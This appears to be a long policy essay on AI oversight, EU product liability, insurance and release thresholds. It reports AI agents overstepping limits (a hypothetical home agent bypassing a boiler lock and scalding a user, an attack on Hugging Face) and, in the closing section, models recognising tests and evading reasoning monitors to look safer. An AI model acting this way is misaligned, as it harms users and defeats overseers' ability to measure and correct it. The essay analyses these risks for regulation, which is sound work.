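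A stronger reason to keep an overseer is that the error rate may change without warning. Suppose the system normally errs in 1% of cases, but a bad update raises this to 20%. The overseer then lowers the rate to 10.8%, an improvement of 9.2 percentage points, but on an ordinary day the overseer raises it by 0.49 points. The overseer therefore reduces errors overall only if more than about one day in 20 is a bad one. That would be a very poor record for any system, and someone watching the overall rate of disagreement should notice such a jump within days. The risk of sudden changes is a good argument for having people watch the system, though not necessarily for having them approve each decision.

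A law that fixes the form of oversight can become harmful as the technology improves. Legislators would do better to require evidence that the oversight reduces harm, and new evidence after major updates.

### Responsibility without control

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. He concludes that the policies make matters worse, because they give agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and a person to blame when something goes wrong. An agency that wanted to use a bad risk score might have to abandon it if it had to defend the score on its merits. If an official is nominally in charge of each decision, the agency can say that the score is only advice.

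Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

In the knee study, clinicians caught most of the system's errors, which counts against the first step of the argument as a general claim. But they were checking one well-defined thing that doctors can later verify by surgery. In many of the government decisions that concern Green, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, officials have much less to go on. His remedy requires only that oversight fail often enough to justify making agencies test it.

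Some safeguards in European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may be able to avoid them by adding a person to the process. Wilson and colleagues call mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system look safe "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The EU's highest court has narrowed this legal loophole. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the court held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

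The person added to the process may also take the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Many accounts blamed the pilots' errors and put less emphasis on the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude before they had to take over in an emergency.

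*Benavides v. Tesla* tested how far such blame-shifting works in court. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

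Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault. He had looked away, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The claimants replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million for its one-third share of the responsibility and $200 million in punitive damages.

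The verdict fits Elish's account only in part. The human received most of the blame, but a driver who searches the floor for his phone deserves much of it. The jury rejected the idea that telling a person to supervise relieves the manufacturer of responsibility for how people will predictably supervise. One jury's verdict does not bind other courts, but unlike a rule that blamed only the driver, it gives manufacturers a financial reason to design for drivers who get bored.

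### Designing oversight that works

Researchers who defend oversight accept most of these criticisms. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, so just signing a form would not qualify. In their view, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

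They also divide the work among several people. For example, when software looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct its report on a particular patient in real time. A system designer can watch for a gradual decline in accuracy over thousands of patients and retrain the software. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to insist that the designer does this. The designer has time to think and can see patterns that no single scan reveals, which restores two of the senior doctor's advantages.

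Baum and Laux also distinguish between a person acting as a gate, who must approve an action before it happens, and a person acting as a switch, who can step in while the system otherwise carries on. A gate suits rare and dangerous actions, where a delay does little harm compared with what the action could do. A switch is useless if the system acts too fast for a person to intervene. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking as it happens, but a person can set the brakes' sensitivity in advance and adjust it after reviewing the record. Baum and Laux think that limits of this kind may remain workable for AI agents even when watching each action is not.

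Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet well understood. A review of reviews, *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, found that publications generally recommended remedies for bias without assessing how well they worked, although some individual experiments have tested them. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the AI system's diagnosis in the range where it misled clinicians most would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they calculated this from existing data and did not test it with clinicians reading scans. In a later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding weak predictions helped only when the person was a better judge than the AI system. Hiding predictions may therefore stop helping as AI systems improve, as can human oversight itself.

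Deployers can measure their own overseers without waiting for a general theory. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need direct testing. The simplest test is to insert known errors into ordinary work and count how many the overseer catches. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Adding cases where the system is known to be right would also show how often overseers wrongly override it, and a regulator could then do the calculation above with real numbers. Such testing partly answers Bauer's objection that capability is invisible, though he thinks only a promise to pay for failures can certify it. Telling overseers their results would also give them the feedback that most experiments left out.

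Planted errors are limited to failures that someone has thought of. They show whether an overseer notices a wrong dose, but give little evidence of whether the overseer would notice a kind of failure that no one has seen before.

Measuring would also reveal whether overseers are losing their skill over time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who rely on AI may gradually lose the skill they need to check it, and argues that hospitals should deliberately maintain that skill. Senior doctors became good judges of junior work by doing it themselves for years. If AI systems take over that work, future overseers may not develop the same judgment, even if today's overseers are competent.

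### Supervision inside teams of AI agents

When many AI agents work together, a person cannot read everything they do, so other agents have to do some of the supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practices from human organisations help. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them.

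A single agent mostly favoured safety, but a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model often did not. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for two weaker ones. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the team's behaviour on another task.

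The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1960s. A bystander is less likely to help a stranger when others are present, because each assumes that someone else will act. The agents in a team kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than an agent working alone to test the whole program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues took these three behaviours into account, the average gap between one agent and a team shrank from 24 points to four. In the news task, the behaviours explained part of the gap for only one model.

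Familiar remedies such as having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. This returned teams to about the level of a single agent in the sepsis task and close to that level in the news task for every model but one. First-aid instructors similarly teach people to point at one bystander and ask that person to call an ambulance.

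The results support borrowing selectively from human organisations. Clear responsibility backed by authority worked for the AI teams, but peer review, which many professions rely on, did not. One likely reason is that human reviewers bring different training and experience, whereas these reviewers were copies of the model under review. All five models came from Anthropic, and the teams were small and had no hostile members. "Safer" meant spending more money than the instructions allowed, so the single agent's choice is a reasonable target but not the only defensible one.

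A safety lead that runs on the same model as its team may share the team's blind spots, so a person would still have to supervise it. Supervising one lead is easier than reading the work of eight programmers. The experiment also suggests what the lead's role should include. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's refusal to take part did not stop the others.

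## Liability without fault and insurance

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger has to compensate the people it mauls, however strong the cage was. American courts usually apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about defective products, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025).

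Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that nobody yet expects. Suppose a $3 million study has a one in five chance of finding and preventing a flaw that would do $40 million of damage. If no reasonable developer would have foreseen the flaw, the developer would owe nothing under a negligence rule, so the study would only cost it money. Under strict liability, the study would save the developer an average of $8 million in liability. If a developer cannot find out how dangerous a model is, strict liability also gives it a reason to release the model to fewer people, because every extra use adds to what the developer may have to pay.

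Even when liability does not require carelessness, it can still require that the harm was foreseeable. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent spilled at an English tannery seeped into a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The claim fell under an old strict liability rule about dangerous things that escape from land, but the House of Lords rejected it because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened. Legislators who want AI developers to pay for unforeseeable harm therefore have to decide how far strict liability should extend to it.

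### What the EU's new rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) is the most important recent attempt at liability without fault. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving fault, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products.

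Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. The recitals add that this includes software people use over the internet, and that AI developers count as manufacturers. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. The directive does not count information as a product, which could matter for chatbots. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* predicts that European courts will see claims like those in America that blame chatbots for depression or suicide. In such a case, the company might argue that the harm came from the chatbot's words, which are information, while the user's family might argue that it came from the software's design.

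Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 lists death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of data that is not for professional use. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. Hugging Face could not have claimed after the attack in July 2026 because it is a company. OpenAI would probably also have had a defence under Article 11, since it had not put the prototype on the market.

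These limits exclude much of what people currently sue over. Most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities, according to a lawyer in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a company releases a home AI agent in January 2027 and runs it on its own servers. In June, Lena, a customer in Germany, asks it to stop her shower from running cold. The agent bypasses a lock in the boiler's software and removes the limit that keeps tap water from scalding. The water badly burns her. The agent could bypass such locks from the start, but nobody had seen it do so before.

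Under Article 10, Lena must prove that the agent was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. She does not have to prove that the company was careless.

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers what the public at large may expect, so a long list of warnings would not protect the company. The court must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. A recital adds that a manufacturer whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. But recitals only guide interpretation, and Lena's agent learned nothing new after release. She would do better to rely on the general test, because few people expect a household assistant to be able to scald them.

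Other products would be harder to judge. *Product Liability in the Age of AI* considers three ways to do it: comparing an AI system with a person, comparing it with other AI systems, and weighing the costs and benefits of an extra safeguard. All three are difficult, partly because a system can be safer than people overall and still make mistakes that no person would, and partly because the effect of different training data is hard to prove.

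Lena also needs evidence, most of which the company holds. If she shows enough to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. Countries are implementing this differently. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's includes no fines to enforce disclosure.

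Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what Lena cannot prove:

- It presumes a defect if the company withholds the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the agent was defective and the injury is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes a defect, causation or both, provided that Lena shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

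The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Lena does not have to explain how the model works, which removes one of the main obstacles to a negligence claim over a neural network.

If the company built its agent on another developer's model, and the model made the agent defective, Lena can claim the full amount from either company. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but neither that cap nor any other contract term can limit what any of these companies owes Lena under the directive.

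### When surprise is still an excuse

The company's best answer is the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). The company must prove that, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew, so the defence fails if a researcher elsewhere had published a test that would have revealed the problem.

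The timing depends on how long the manufacturer controls the product. Under Article 4(5), a product stays within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can supply updates. A model on the company's own servers therefore stays within its control as long as the service runs. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period" of control. A company might argue that ignorance at release is enough, but the matching recital mentions only the period of control, which supports a stricter reading.

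| When the defect first became discoverable | Lena's claim in Germany | The same claim in Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Before release in January | Defence fails | No defence available |
| In March, three months before the accident | Defence probably fails | No defence available |
| Only through the accident in June | Defence may succeed | No defence available |

Manufacturers are also normally exempt from liability if a defect probably arose after release, but Article 11(2) removes that exemption where the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. If an April update had given the agent its new ability, the company could not avoid liability by showing that the ability arose after release. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the ability, because Article 11(2) does not remove the development-risk defence.

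A substantially modified AI system counts as a new product, even if the modification comes from the system's own continuous learning. A court would then assess the state of knowledge as of a later date. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that European product law treats a modification as a single event, but an agent that keeps adapting may never have a clear moment of change.

The hardest question is what "discoverable" means for a capability. Anyone with access to the agent could have asked it to change the boiler settings, so in one sense the capability was easy to find. The company would reply that no method could have found that request among the countless others people might make. If the court asks whether a serious search would probably have found the capability, the case starts to resemble negligence, although the company has the burden of proof and must meet the standard of the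 world's best knowledge.

An English case on the 1985 directive favours Lena. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags. The High Court held that the defence covers unknown risks but not known risks that the producer cannot detect in a particular item. By the same reasoning, a company that knew agents sometimes get past software locks could not use the defence because it had failed to detect that they could get past this one. The decision does not bind EU courts. The company would also describe the risk more narrowly, so the level of detail in that description matters here much as it does in negligence.

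The defence could also reward secrecy. If outsiders cannot study a closed model, the developer will hold most of the knowledge about it, and it may be hard to show that anyone else could have found the defect. Disclosure under Article 9 would help only if the developer had run the relevant tests.

Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence. They can add new exclusions only for specific kinds of product, and these must be proportionate and serve the public interest, so a country could try to exclude the defence for AI agents. Covington found that Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden were keeping the defence, some with exceptions. Finland was continuing to exclude it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) identifies two of the exceptions, medicines in Hungary and genetic engineering in Germany.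 Luxembourg excluded the defence under the 1985 directive, but Reed Smith had found no public progress there on the new law by late summer.

In most of these countries, the first person injured by an undiscoverable capability may get no compensation, while the next person injured in the same way can probably claim. This exception is narrow for a kitchen appliance but more serious for a model that millions of people use at once, because thousands could be hurt before anyone understands the first accident.

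### The directive the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would still have required claimants to prove fault but made that easier. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. These rules would have helped people whose losses the product directive doesn't cover, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system.

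The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and published the withdrawal that October. It saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face revived the argument over AI liability, including liability for harm that occurs during testing. Jahangir (2026) discusses such harm with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The new product directive already covers an AI product that burns someone in this way, but her proposal to cover testing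 and development would fill a gap.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act relies on duties and fines, and gives injured people no right to compensation.

### The case for covering the most capable models

Some proposals would go further than product liability and make developers of the most capable models strictly liable to outsiders, including companies such as Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI and no means of inspecting its test network. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that emergent behaviour limits what rules based on prediction can achieve and so makes liability after the event more important. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a proposal to protect companies with certified systems from most lawsuits, impose strict liability for uncertified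 systems and make insurance compulsory.

The idea has some political support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that US senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models.

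Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial stake in preventing accidents. They could demand safeguards and charge careless customers more. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

Insurers do not always take on this role. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff on insurance against hacking. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced security requirements inconsistently and may have helped finance extortion by reimbursing ransoms. An AI insurer that cannot inspect its customers' systems would probably do little better.

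### Harms too large to pay for, and products too costly to sell

Strict liability deters a company only up to what it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger.

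Insurance helps only up to the limits of its cover. OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single copyright case. Regulators have to rely mainly on prevention for accidents whose harms would far exceed any company's assets.

Strict liability may also keep useful products off the market, because a company that pays for every injury its system causes does not necessarily earn anything from the injuries it prevents. The problem is worst when competing human providers are liable only for carelessness.

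Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance and would have to pay for the 50 injuries caused by carelessness. A driverless fleet under strict liability would pay for every injury it caused. It would pay less than the drivers if it injured 18 people over the same distance, but a fleet that injured 80 would pay more and might lose business to them, even though it would injure 20 fewer people. Applying strict liability to both would remove this distortion, though it would be a large change for ordinary motorists.

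This objection is weaker for dangers that bring customers no benefit, such as a model's tendency to attack other people's computers. Finland has also long operated without the development-risk defence, which suggests that companies can operate under a stricter rule, although one small country is limited evidence about an industry concentrated elsewhere.

### Why shared flaws are hard to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 a year, and roughly 80 to 120 in 95% of years. A $1,000 premium from each business covers the losses in an average year. Only about one year in 1,000 would bring more than 130 losses, so the insurer needs about $3 million in reserve on top of premiums.

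Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a shared flaw that has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss at all of them. Losses still average 100 a year, but one year in 100 has 10,000 and the rest have none. The insurer collects $10 million a year but must be able to pay $1 billion. If investors want 8% a year for committing the extra capital, that adds more than $7,000 to each $1,000 premium, compared with about $25 when losses are independent.

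Most real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, n the number of customers and p the chance of loss, then the variance of the yearly total is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from the average.

| Correlation between any two customers | Average losses a year | Standard deviation |
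|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of just 0.01 between customers' losses makes the results ten times as variable. When losses are independent, adding customers makes total losses vary less relative to their average, but at a correlation of 0.01 the standard deviation of total losses never falls much below their average, however many customers join.

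The insurer also has trouble learning what to charge. When losses are independent, one year gives the insurer about 100 examples, enough to estimate the risk reasonably well. With a shared flaw, the chance of ten years without a loss is about 90% if the annual risk is 1%, and about 60% if it is 5%. A decade without losses is therefore likely in both cases, even though the fair premium is five times higher in the second, and the model will have changed many times in those ten years.

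Spreading customers across different models would help. If ten equal groups each used a model with an independent 1% risk, there would be 1,000 losses in about one year in ten, and a year with 10,000 would be extraordinarily rare. But models from different companies can share weaknesses, as Kelly and colleagues found with one family of spatial puzzles, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor). The new directive drops that option, and its recitals rule out financial ceilings in national law. This is better for injured people, but it leaves insurers of widely copied software with no legal limit on their customers' liability.

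### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Some insurers responded by preparing to exclude AI. In 2025 W. R. Berkley introduced an exclusion in several kinds of business policy for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three exclusions for generative AI, effective January 2026. They apply to systems that are trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Two of the three can remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, the main harms people can claim for under the EU's new directive. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

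More than 60 American insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April, according to press reports that CSIS cites. CSIS warns that in the worst case a lack of insurance could work almost like a ban on AI in business.

So far the evidence supports a weaker claim than that. A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but AIG, one of the largest insurers to file, said it had no current plans to do so. Insurance Journal reported in July that nobody yet knew how many insurers were adopting the new wording. Many older policies still cover AI because they do not mention it. A person who helped write Verisk's exclusions argues that without them, some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

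Other insurers began to sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as inaccurate output, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays if a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level, which avoids arguments about whether the system was defective. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. These products suit a business with one well-defined system better than a developer whose model is widely used.

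Governments have stepped in before when losses were too large or too closely linked for private insurers to cover. The United States did so for nuclear power in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, and Britain for terrorism in 1993. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, modeled on that of the nuclear industry. CSIS supports preparing a federal backstop but points out that America has only about 100 commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. A single AI model can fail inside thousands of businesses at once, and officials would have to decide whether those losses counted as one event.

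A public backstop would also weaken the incentive that strict liability is meant to create, unless developers paid for it in proportion to their risk. A government would have the same difficulty measuring that risk as private insurers do, but it could at least charge more for models with more users and refuse to cover developers that do not allow inspections.

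## Tests, thresholds and limited release before wide use

No developer could pay for an accident that did a trillion dollars of damage, so regulators have to act on harms of that size before a model reaches the public, when they know least about it. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) applies to AI a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, society depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

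### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold. A model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion fragments needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which also exceeds the higher threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models).

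| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Heavier duties | For every model over the trigger | If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year | If the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
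| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Act presumes that a model above the EU threshold poses a "systemic risk". Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks after their model reaches the threshold or they learn that it will. They must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find.

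*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) sets two levels of duty. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report, no later than the day of release, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) uses nearly identical wording. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California requires developers to disclose information to the public, while the EU requires them to disclose it to regulators. Public reports let outside researchers check a company's reasoning, but the company may remove trade secrets and security details.

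New York's law was stricter at first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the original penalties were ten times as high, and that developers counted as large based on computation rather than revenue. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer with the heavier duties. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

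The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training begins, because they already know roughly how large the model and the training text will be. Outsiders may also be able to check. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the largest training runs need so much equipment that the companies supplying the computing power could detect an unreported one.

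The disadvantage is that computation is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose a dangerous skill needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today and this amount halves every eight months. In two years it would need 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold, and eight months later it would be below the European one too. The Commission can lower its threshold or designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

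Changes to an existing model that take little computing power can also fall below the threshold. California's law covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. It would not cover a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model, although even narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Giving a model new software tools can make it more dangerous without further training.

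The revenue test also lets a new company with billions of dollars from investors but few customers train an extremely capable model without having to publish a safety framework. California's legislators recognised that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks, and said another law might be needed to address them. Regulators can reasonably use compute thresholds to decide which developers to watch, but they need other evidence to decide which models are dangerous.

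### Capability thresholds and promises to pause

A capability threshold triggers safeguards when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. It corresponds to the danger much more closely than a compute threshold does, but American legislators have let developers set their own capability thresholds. California requires large developers to describe how they define and assess theirs.

The law does define the catastrophic risks that the thresholds are for. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. The attack on Hugging Face appears to have done far less damage than that. Because the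 risk must be "foreseeable", a developer may also argue, as in negligence law, that nobody could have foreseen the danger it failed to assess.

California's law gives no official the power to block a release, but it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A promise not to release a dangerous model is therefore binding while it stays in the framework. A developer that drops the promise has to publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

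Companies can withdraw such promises, as Anthropic's case shows. Its first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

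The argument for the change is serious. If one company pauses while its rivals carry on, it delays the danger only slightly and may let a less careful developer take the lead. But a promise to pause matters most when keeping it is expensive, and a company that will pause only if everyone else does lets its least careful rival decide. Kolt describes the underlying problem as a market failure, since developers do not bear the harms that are spread across society. A legal threshold that applied to every competitor at once would remove most of the reason to abandon a pause, at least within one country.

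OpenAI's thresholds have not prevented release either. AISI said its hardest network test supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI released both models with safeguards. The effect of a capability threshold therefore depends on what the developer must do once a model crosses it, and on whether testers can tell that it has.

### What a clean test result means

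If a model breaks into a secure network during a test, it can break into such networks. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

The difference matters most when the test is weak. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let s be the probability that the test would reveal it. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

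q(1 − s) / (1 − qs)

| Chance that the test reveals the capability | If the prior probability was 10% | If it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% |

A clean result from a weak test should barely change anyone's mind. Testers can make the test stronger by hiring experts, allowing more attempts, training the model on similar tasks and switching off the safeguards that make it refuse. But they can seldom calculate s, because they do not know what they missed. CFG compares them to people on an Easter egg hunt who have not been told how many eggs there are. It also reports that AISI will not designate any system as "safe".

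Tests are weakest against dangers that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tested whether American mortgage companies could survive bad economic conditions, but the test scenarios did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

The wording of a threshold can encourage good or bad testing. If a developer has to add safeguards only when tests reveal a dangerous capability, weak tests save it money. Requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule the capability out gives it a reason to pay for better tests, since weak ones would leave it with the cost of the safeguards. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra is the kind of admission that would trigger safeguards under the second rule. That rule is better for severe harms, but developers could not satisfy it if regulators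 demanded proof that a model had no dangerous capabilities of any kind.

### Models that notice the test

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, just as a driver may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanied its release in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

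Suppose that a model misbehaves in a proportion r of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a proportion a of the tests. Testers will then see it misbehave at a rate of

(1 − a) × r

If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, an older model that otherwise misbehaves in 2% of cases and recognises half its tests would have a measured rate of 1%. A newer model that otherwise misbehaves in 4% of cases but recognises 80% of its tests would have a measured rate of 0.8%. The newer model would look slightly safer, although it misbehaves twice as often when it doesn't recognise a test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct this error.

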